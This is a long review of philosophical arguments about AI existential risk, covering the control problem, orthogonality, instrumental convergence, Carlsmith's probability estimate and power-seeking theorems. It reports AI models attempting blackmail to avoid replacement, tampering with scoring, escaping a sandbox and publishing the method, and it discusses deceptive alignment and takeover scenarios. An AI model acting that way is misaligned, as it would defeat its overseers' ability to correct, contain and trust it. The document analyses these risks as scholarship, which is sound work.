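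Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires that are strong enough to override them. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Parfit considers this man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

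Häggström (2021) finds both the thesis and the argument as a whole already implicit in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Müller and Michael Cannon object that "intelligence" has one meaning in the argument's claim that machines will outgrow our control and another in its claim that intelligence is separate from goals.

The orthogonality thesis is a good reply to anyone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence is impossible. But it doesn't address the view that one is merely improbable, because two features can be logically independent and still nearly always occur together.

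Other critics, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, accuse people who worry about the control problem of attributing human traits to machines. Vold and Harris answer that the argument doesn't require a machine to feel anger or want revenge. They quote Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the real risk "isn't malice, but competence". A machine could harm people without hating them, just as the builders of a hydroelectric dam can flood an ants' nest without hating the ants.

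They use the word "motivations" loosely, following Daniel Dennett, who holds that we can describe a system as having goals whenever this helps us predict what it does. The argument therefore doesn't require the system to be conscious, but the system must pursue some goal consistently enough for the description to fit. The critics might doubt that too.

### Three difficulties with human values

Designers choose a system's initial goals, so they could try to choose good ones. Vold and Harris say that this might avoid C2. Strictly speaking, it would not, because C2 is about what people could build, and building a safe system doesn't make it impossible to build a dangerous one. Alignment would make a disaster less likely if enough designers managed it. Vold and Harris give three reasons why it is hard and refer readers to Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter on it in the same handbook.

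One difficulty is identifying our values. People are often confused about what they value, and cultures seem to disagree, though some psychologists think they share a basic set of commitments. A designer who believes that only happiness matters in the end has just one value to put into the machine, while one who believes in many separate values has to find them all, and some may conflict in ways that nobody can resolve. Russell thinks that leaving out something people care about is one of the most common causes of misalignment.

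Moral disagreement seems less important when the risk is extinction, because hardly any moral code permits killing everyone. Designers could rule that out without settling the rest of ethics. The greater worry is that they will leave out a necessary instruction. For example, someone who asked a machine to fix the oceans would not think to tell it to preserve the oxygen people breathe.

Even people who know what they value may state it badly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, without considering that this would include his food and his wife. Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for picking up dirt, and learns to dump the dirt and pick it up again. Real AI systems frequently find loopholes like this.

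Vold and Harris doubt that these cases are evidence about much more intelligent systems. Their doubt is fair, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. A more intelligent system would be better at working out what its designers meant, but it would also be better at finding loopholes, and it could understand their intentions without caring about them.

The last difficulty is that human values are flawed. People often treat one another and other animals badly, and a powerful machine that shared our values perfectly might amplify our faults. It might also stop us from improving. Such a machine, built in a society that accepted slavery, might have kept slavery going indefinitely. This worry is mainly about a bad future rather than no future, so it supports an existential risk only on the broader definitions, which include a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

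### From subgoals to an existential threat

P4 adds to the instrumental convergence thesis the claim that some of the shared subgoals are bad for people. The main reason is that AI systems and humans would compete for resources. Gabriel and Ghazavi, in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), report Russell's view that a machine would keep acquiring resources "without limit" until it came into conflict with us.

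Vold and Harris quote Bostrom's similar claim that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, but they leave out the conditions he attached to it in 2012. He was writing about a superintelligence with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. It could settle much of the universe by launching one spacecraft that could copy itself. Even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, it might go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Bostrom says that a system that can't easily acquire and use resources may often find it not worth the effort, and that the same may hold for one whose competitors are equally powerful.

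These conditions matter for Vold and Harris's version because the decisive strategic advantage it describes may cover only a few domains, and a system with such a narrow advantage could easily have rivals. P4 therefore has the least support when applied to the narrow systems that make P1 easy to accept.

P4 can't apply to every AI system either. A system that shared our values would collect resources for our benefit. Vold and Harris seem to accept this, because they say alignment would avoid P4. In that case, P4 should be that *misaligned* AI systems are likely to converge on subgoals that are bad for humans.

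P4 also appears to conflict with P2. If we can't predict what advanced systems will do, how do we know that they will seek resources? Bostrom answers that we can predict some of a system's subgoals even if we can't predict the particular actions it will take to achieve them. Deep Blue was predictable in the same limited way.

With these repairs, C3 follows, as long as the system is powerful enough to do damage on an existential scale. But C3 is very modest. It is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat in the same sense that it is possible to build a nuclear arsenal much bigger than any today. C3 does not establish whether anyone will build such a system, or whether it would then kill everybody.

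Someone could accept C3 and not worry at all. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi (2016) wrote that true AI is "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible", and advised people not to lose sleep over it. AI has changed a great deal since then, and his judgement may look very different now. But even at the time, C3 could not have shown that he was wrong. That would require further premises, for example that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. Carlsmith's argument has premises of this kind. Bostrom's conclusion in 2012 was closer to C3. He wrote that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share our values or leave us alone.

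### Races and weapons

Vold and Harris discuss two further sources of existential risk, AI races and the weaponization of AI. They call these "equally important", but the control problem takes up about thirteen pages of their preprint and the other two together take up fewer than eight. They give the control problem more space because it is novel and because they find the theory of misuse more straightforward.

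An unfamiliar argument needs more explanation, so the space it gets doesn't show how large the danger is. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power and easier access to dangerous technologies it would give people, rather than the possibility that a rogue machine might escape control. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible. A reader who stopped after Vold and Harris's discussion of the control problem could easily make the same mistake.

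One part of the argument about races is Bostrom's point that a close race gives each team a reason to skimp on safety. Safety measures take time to install and might also make a system slower or less capable, a handicap that only a team with a long lead could accept. Vold and Harris grant that skimping on safety would not be an existential risk directly, but would become one by making it more likely that somebody builds a system they can't control. This part of the argument therefore depends on the control problem, and anyone who rejects C3 has reason to fear only lesser accidents from careless developers, not extinction.

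Talk of a race could also lead to war. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worry that military language encourages governments to see each other as enemies. A government that expected a rival to gain technological dominance might attack before that happened. The war might not involve AI, and Vold and Harris leave open whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

A government might strike first because it feared for its hidden submarines. This danger to nuclear deterrence doesn't require a superintelligence, or even a system with goals of its own. But Vold and Harris note earlier in the chapter that experts think even a nuclear war would be relatively unlikely to cause human extinction, so the argument is stronger as a case for catastrophic risk than for existential risk.

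They also discuss weaponization, in which people might use AI to hack satellites, launch a country's nuclear missiles or remove the oxygen from the air. Such cases are easy to imagine, they say, though the damage would have to be enormous to count as existential. They also consider lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. These could make war easier to start and more common. More frequent wars would lead to extinction only through a series of further events, such as collapsing states and mass murder on a huge scale.

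### Direct and indirect risks

Vold and Harris judge nearly all these risks to be indirect, meaning that, like nuclear war, they would probably not kill everyone outright. They take the term from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), in which Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg ask how a danger starts, how it becomes a global catastrophe and how it then reaches everyone. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues separate these stages because people have a chance to stop the danger at each one. Vold and Harris add that a risk counts as direct only if it can reach everyone.

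By that test, some of their examples look direct. Russell's catalyst would reach everyone, because we all breathe the same air. They count a deadly toxin in the air as a direct risk, and it is hard to see why poison should count when a lack of oxygen does not. They may be thinking of the suffocation as a side effect, but they count a gamma-ray burst as direct even though it has no aims.

The same problem arises with a scenario from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in which a powerful AI system wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives. Vold and Harris discuss this scenario separately from the control problem, as a case of AI that turns malicious. They suggest that such an AI would need something like consciousness, which we are far from being able to build.

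This is hard to reconcile with their earlier reply to Ng and LeCun that a dangerous system needs neither consciousness nor malice. A machine that killed people because they might switch it off would be acting on the same instrumental reasoning that supports P4. Bostrom had already written that a machine built to calculate pi could have a reason to eliminate threats to itself, and that humans might be among those threats. So if the control problem argument works, it supports a direct risk as well as an indirect one.

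Vold and Harris also use "indirect" in a second sense, for cases in which AI is only one link in a chain of causes. For example, AI might only help someone design a virus, which could then kill everyone directly. "Indirect" doesn't mean less serious in either sense, since deaths from starvation after a catastrophe are as bad as deaths from the catastrophe itself. However, an indirect extinction might leave more time to respond.

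Later writers have developed the idea of indirect risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argue that AI can contribute to existential risk through its effects on power and information security, even without hypothetical future abilities. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes decisive risks, which come from a sudden overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms. Her distinction concerns how the damage develops, while Vold and Harris's mostly concerns how it reaches people.

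### A "very low" probability

At the end of their discussion of the control problem, Vold and Harris call it a "(very) low probability risk". They say the risk depends critically on what motivations an advanced AI system might have and how far it could change the world. They suggest that the best-known scenarios, such as the paperclip machine, can charitably be treated as toy examples of a broader danger that remains possible, though the scenarios are so odd that Vold and Harris are tempted to dismiss them as science fiction. They also think direct risks from AI are even less probable than indirect ones.

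Earlier in the chapter, they said that they did not aim to assign probabilities. "Very low" is still a judgement about probability, even if it is not a number and they perhaps meant it only as a rough impression. None of their premises supports it, because C1, C2 and C3 are all about what is possible.

Vold and Harris may have reasoned that the argument depends on several uncertain claims all being true. This makes the conclusion less probable than any one of the claims, but it doesn't establish how improbable the conclusion is. If there are five claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 20% each, it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Vold and Harris give no reason to prefer the 20% figure to the 80% one.

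They also reach this verdict before discussing races between developers, and do not return to it. If competition leads developers to skip safety work, a loss of control becomes more likely than it would be with careful developers. The chapter does not make clear whether "very low" assumes careful developers or ones who skip safety work to compete.

Vold and Harris think some extreme scenarios deserve attention even if they are extremely unlikely, as long as they are plausible. This helps explain how they could call the risk very low in a chapter they wrote to convince other academics to take it seriously. In their conclusion they don't mention probability again, and say only that the early concerns about a misaligned superintelligence have changed over time and have not gone away.

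## The Philosophy Compass survey of 2024: why AI systems might seek power

Vold and Harris's argument ends with a claim about what people could build. Bales and colleagues ask whether people plausibly will build it, and they organise the case around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would develop and deploy such dangerous systems. They call this worry the Problem of Power-Seeking. It needs an answer to all four questions, since a power-seeking system wouldn't cause a catastrophe if it couldn't get power or if nobody deployed it.

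### How AI systems might gain power

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful for most goals. Money and computing power are examples, and so is staying switched on, since a system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off. Bales and colleagues add in a footnote that people might also give AI systems power-seeking goals deliberately. If a government told a system to win a war, that goal would explain why the system sought power, without the thesis.

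The survey describes three ways in which AI systems that seek power might gain it. A supercapable system, one far better than any human at the tasks that bring power, could run sophisticated misinformation campaigns, develop new weapons or make a fortune on the stock market. Less capable systems might succeed through numbers, which the survey calls "supernumerosity" and credits to the writer Holden Karnofsky. Because software is easy to copy, one capable system could soon become a huge population. People might also hand power to AI systems voluntarily because the systems do useful work. Armies, for example, might let them control drones.

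Each route has a weak point. Supercapability requires abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated in all areas. Sheer numbers require much less ability, but the copies have to cooperate against people, and copies of the same program may not share a goal. If each copy's goal is to maximise its own score, they are rivals. Voluntary handover requires neither great ability nor cooperation, but it isn't power-seeking, because the systems did not seek the power people gave them. It belongs in this argument only if the systems later use that power against the people who gave it to them.

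Joseph Carlsmith, whose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the most detailed version of the argument, stresses that an AI system could seek power without getting it. Its skill at hacking matters only relative to the computer security of its day. It might try to get more computer chips, but the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. And a system that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to a large organisation with AI systems of its own.

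If AI systems gained power on a large scale, they might compete for resources that people need, or disempower people to stop them from interfering. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also actively work against the people trying to contain it.

### Why anyone would deploy such a system

Bales and colleagues give three reasons why people might deploy dangerous systems anyway. Some people will not take the risk seriously, just as some are unconcerned about climate change. Competing companies and governments may neglect safety. And a system might be deceptively aligned, meaning it appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after deployment.

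The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that humans create AI systems and can design them to be safe. Companies also have a motive to do so, because a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but say that good intentions help only if developers can tell in advance which systems will misbehave. They give two reasons to doubt that developers can, both from reinforcement learning. In this method, designers score a system's attempts at a task and adjust it to score better, without telling it how to do the task.

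The score, or reward, may be wrong, as it was for the boat-racing program. Researchers call this reward misspecification. But a system can also go wrong when the reward is right. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept picking them up in places with no monsters, where they were useless. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, training produces a goal that works in the situations the agent has met but not in new ones. A better reward would have fixed the boat-racing program, but the apple collector's designers could have found its fault only by testing it in a different environment.

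Neither program did any harm, and neither was seeking power. Developers and evaluators have since reported behaviour closer to power-seeking. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a fictional scenario in which the model read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, though Anthropic had deliberately left it few other options. The same year, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up programs, sometimes tampered with the scoring instead. In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a test in which an early version was told to break out of a restricted computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Carlsmith had predicted "warning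 shots" like these, including attempts to escape confinement and manipulate rewards, and expected researchers to provoke many of them on purpose. Staged tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it in ordinary use.

However, warning shots might not lead to a solution. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour their developers would catch, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained.

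### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith had covered much of the same ground in 2021, in a form that let him assign a probability to each step. He considers what will happen by 2070, and his argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand reasonably well what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

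Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last column matches each premise to one of the survey's questions.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Why AI might get power |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Why we would deploy it |
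| It will be much harder to build aligned APS systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Why we would deploy it |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Why AI might seek power |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Why AI might get power |
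| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Why this would be catastrophic |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without revising the figures for the individual premises.

Carlsmith's premises match the four questions only roughly. Bales and colleagues report forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive, but none of their questions is about timing. Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, which he gives a 65% chance. If that were certain, his other figures would give an overall estimate of about 7.9%. His fourth premise also partly covers how AI systems could get power, since a system has to be fairly successful at that before it can do a trillion dollars of damage.

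The two premises assigned 40% lower the total probability the most. One is the claim about alignment, where Carlsmith sets a fairly low standard for safety. He counts a system as aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it will meet. A system with terrible goals could still pass because it is well guarded or never gets an opportunity to seek power. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems unless they deceive the testers, and he isn't sure how common such deception would be.

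The other 40% is for the step from serious damage to complete disempowerment. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. After failures on that scale, governments might ban products or agree on international rules. Carlsmith mentions that societies have held back from nuclear power and human cloning. But he also mentions climate change, which is still getting worse decades after scientists reached a consensus.

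Carlsmith rightly puts little weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which would lower the total for any argument with many premises. To check for this, he wrote a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The check is weak because he already knew the result of the six-premise version. The figure is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, since AI systems might disempower people even if one of the premises were false.

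Carlsmith's premises are more useful than his overall estimate because readers can point to the ones they disagree with. Pinker, for example, should put the third premise well below 40%. Unlike Vold and Harris's "very low", Carlsmith's estimate comes with reasons that a reader can change one at a time.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Many people suspect that an AI system as intelligent as a human would come to want roughly what humans want. Defenders of the argument usually reply with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think this reply equivocates. They reduce the standard case for existential risk to two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. They argue that the second premise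 needs a notion of general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If they are right, the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises.

The difference matters because, according to the objection Bales and colleagues describe, general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. A system would need this ability to be intelligent enough to threaten humanity, but the ability would also lead it to look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might give up a goal like making paperclips.

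Bales and colleagues reply that, historically, people capable of reflection have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their own goals in this way. If human intelligence can coexist with dangerous aims, it is hard to see why artificial intelligence could not.

Their notion of supercapability suggests another reply. A system that was good enough at engineering, hacking and persuasion could be dangerous whether or not it was intelligent in some richer sense. Müller and Cannon would have to show that nothing can be that good at these tasks without also questioning its goals. That would be surprising, since a general can plan a campaign brilliantly without asking whether the war is just. They would also have to show that a system that questioned its goals would reach conclusions we like. Carlsmith doubts this. He writes that if you programmed a system to lose at chess, making it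 more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win.

### Which goals, and which subgoals

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, raises a more practical objection. He argues that safety depends on the goals AI systems will actually have, which won't be a random selection from all possible goals because they will depend on what developers intend, how they train the systems and what the technology allows. Bales and colleagues recognize that both of Bostrom's theses could therefore be true but irrelevant. Gaining resources might help with most possible goals but not with the ones AI systems end up with. Likewise, high intelligence might be compatible with most goals in principle but not with these particular ones.

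The survey concludes that people who defend the power-seeking argument should say more about which goals are likely, or else explain why future goals might be nearly arbitrary. The shield collector's goal was not random, because anyone could see how it arose in training, but it was still not the goal its designers wanted. Goertzel's point therefore doesn't remove the danger, but it changes the question from what most possible minds would want to what kinds of mistake training tends to produce.

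Other critics have examined the supposed convergent subgoals one at a time. Peter Salib argues that AI systems may not want to improve themselves, because a system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, the same problem we have with AI systems. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what rational agents would do if their basic desires were picked at random. It finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards preserving their own desires, as Bostrom predicted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. But Gallow doubts that this would lead an agent to disempower people, since having fewer agents to interact with might reduce its options.

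Bales and colleagues describe Gallow's results as mixed and point out that Goertzel's objection applies to those results too. If real AI systems will not have random desires, a proof that randomly chosen desires don't favour power-seeking is no more conclusive than a proof that they do.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) have since disputed one of the subgoals Gallow accepted. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they deny that instrumental rationality gives an agent a reason to keep its goals. Someone who loses interest in learning the piano is not failing to take the means to a goal they have, because they no longer have that goal. The obvious reply is that a paperclip machine could foresee that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. The two sides disagree about whether that gives it a reason to resist the change. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an AI system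 might let people correct its goals more readily than Bostrom feared, but it could still want money and computing power.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the thesis at a more basic level. Bostrom's argument assumes that gaining resources "promotes" an agent's goals, so it must explain what promoting a goal means. Sharadin considers the main accounts, including the view that something promotes a goal if it makes its achievement more likely, and is not convinced that they support a dangerous form of convergence.

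### Systems without goals

All these disputes assume that AI systems will have goals. Carlsmith thinks many will, because a system that plans towards an objective is well suited to complicated tasks. Developers might build such systems on purpose, as the makers of Auto-GPT did in 2023 when they turned a chatbot into an assistant that could act on the internet. Goals might also emerge unintentionally during training, if pursuing a goal is a good way to do the task.

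Eric Drexler, whom Bales and colleagues cite, disagrees, arguing that developers can and should make AI very capable without giving it goals of its own. That would give developers a safer option, but they might not take it. Carlsmith allows for something similar. He gives his second premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because planning and strategic awareness may turn out not to be very useful, for example if collections of specialised systems can do the same work.

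Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a more theoretical reason for expecting AI systems to have goals, known as a coherence argument. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It has then lost three pennies for nothing, and the cycle can repeat. The argument is that a system can rule out such exploitation only if it maximises expected utility, which means giving every outcome a value, weighting each value by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Since advanced systems will avoid exploitation, the argument goes, they will behave as if they had goals of this kind.

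Adam Bales, who co-wrote the survey, and Elliott Thornley have both argued that the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is less direct than this. The fruit example shows only that going round in circles leaves a system worse off, not that the system must be able to compare every pair of outcomes. A system with no preference between two very different outcomes might avoid exploitation by following a simple rule, such as never accepting anything worse than an offer it has already refused.

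Even a successful coherence argument would not show that AI systems are dangerous, because a system whose only goal is to do nothing could still maximise expected utility. If the argument fails, AI systems might still have goals for the practical reasons Carlsmith gives. Bales and colleagues think the debates about both theses, and about whether AI will have goals, are unresolved.

### Tarsney's theorems about power

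In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney tries to find out how much of the instrumental convergence thesis can be proved. He imagines that we know nothing about an agent's final goals except that it has some. To represent this ignorance, he assigns every outcome a value at random, without favouring any outcome over another or ruling out any pattern of values. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for this.

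He defines power as the range of things an agent can bring about. Each plan available to an agent leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Let *L*(A) be the set of lotteries that the agent can choose from in position A. On the simplest definition, A gives more power than B if *L*(B) ⊂ *L*(A), meaning that the agent can do everything in A that it could do in B, and more.

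Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B if A offers every lottery in B and some extra ones. The agent can't do worse by choosing A, because its favourite lottery in B is also available in A. For some possible goals, one of the extra lotteries is better than anything in B, so the agent chooses A. Otherwise it is indifferent and chooses either with equal probability. If A expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose A, because it can take its favourite lottery from B and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

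Survival fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had much the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it.

The results are less helpful, however, when choices involve trade-offs, as real ones usually do. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows the idea. In position A, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

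Suppose the agent is easy to please and gives three outcomes a value of 1 and the fourth a value of 0. In A it can eliminate the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1, while in B the best it can get is 5/6. If it is instead hard to please and gives only one outcome a value of 1, it gets 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. The first agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, while the second wants the power to get the one thing it cares about. We can't tell which position the agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

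This problem disappears as an agent's power becomes nearly absolute. If an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position would be better for it, whatever its goals were. So Tarsney thinks the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. It is much less informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that, and where pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet life. His result therefore supports the survey's first route to power, supercapability, more than a future with many AI systems of similar strength.

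Wanting power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Thorstad's demand for a stronger premise

Thorstad, whose paper appeared in June 2026, thinks the argument needs far more than a desire for power. He separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

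- Certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and argues that the case for existential risk depends on it. Bales and colleagues define the thesis as the much weaker claim that power would be useful. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, very few people who would like a pay rise would want to rule the world.

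One argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit appeals to misalignment. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but the misalignment could be as minor as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument works only if systems care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would accept human disempowerment to get what they want. He thinks the standard examples of training failures don't show this, because they mostly involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

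This is good evidence that the model understood what a human would want, but weaker evidence of how a model would act, because a system can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. METR found that o3 cheated even though it could recognise that users did not want it to. Cheating on a coding test does not show that a model would be willing to disempower humanity, and Thorstad is more convincing when he says that someone has to explain how such failures would grow into that willingness.

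He then turns to formal arguments, mainly a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. In their model an agent moves between states and collects rewards. It can enter a room that leads to several further states, or it can shut down and stay in that state for ever. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. The choice that leaves more options open is best in at least as many of these arrangements as the choice that leaves fewer, so in this sense avoiding shutdown is best for the agent under most goals.

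Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument depends on agents wanting to disempower people. He adds that Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would also gather resources at others' expense.

In his next objection, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rooms, so the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. If this is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If it is wrong, because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what such an agent will do, and it gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown either.

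The last objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it was likely to have. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these outcomes doesn't mean he could easily have turned out to prefer robbing her. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, and an AI system's values will come from its training. Adding more crimes he could commit would produce more shuffled versions in which he is a criminal, without making him any more likely to become one.

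Tarsney's theorems also depend on treating outcomes as interchangeable, so the same objection limits what we can learn from them about real systems. He would probably agree, since he says he has not argued that future AI systems will have random goals. His paper partly answers an earlier version of Thorstad's, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Tarsney shows that power is attractive to an agent about which we know nothing, and Thorstad replies, in effect, that we will know quite a lot about the agents we train.

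Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may be a stronger claim than the argument needs, however. It is about "a wide range" of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways. If developers deploy thousands of different systems, most of them could be law-abiding and the few exceptions could still do great harm. But those exceptions would have to overcome everyone else, including the well-behaved AI systems, which makes Carlsmith's fifth premise harder to satisfy. The number of exceptions will depend on how reliably developers can train systems to have the goals they want. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether that will be hard.

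## The Philosophy Compass survey of 2024: the intelligence explosion

An AI system that seeks power can get it only if it is capable enough. The second argument that Bales and colleagues examine is meant to show that systems this capable could arrive soon after human-level ones. They call the prediction of this rapid improvement, or intelligence explosion, the Singularity Hypothesis.

The basic argument is still the one I. J. Good made in 1965, that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design an even better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected it to be built by 2000.

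"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that is better than us at design might build one that is only slightly better still, which might manage an even smaller improvement, and so on until progress stops. The survey concentrates on two philosophers, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who tried to say what would keep the improvements going.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Bales and colleagues describe AI+ as surpassing "most humans", which is a lower threshold. Chalmers's threshold suits the argument better, because the machine has to be better at designing AI than the AI researchers who built it.

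The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if nobody alive today sees AI++.

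The case for the first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers admits that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for us to copy. In 2010 he thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Bales and colleagues think the progress of deep learning since then makes the premise more plausible.

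The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would be no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If the first AI came from a method that wasn't extendible, it could help researchers find one that was.

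The third premise needs the most support. It depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

### A worked example

If we measure a system's design capacity by the intelligence of the best system it can build, the proportionality thesis is that this best system is always *a* times as intelligent as its designer, for some constant *a*. If *a* is 1.1, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 25 generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8.

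Besides proportionality, Chalmers needs the claim that we are at a "takeoff point", able to create systems more intelligent than ourselves. If *a* were 0.9, the proportionality thesis would still be true, but every system could only build something less intelligent than itself.

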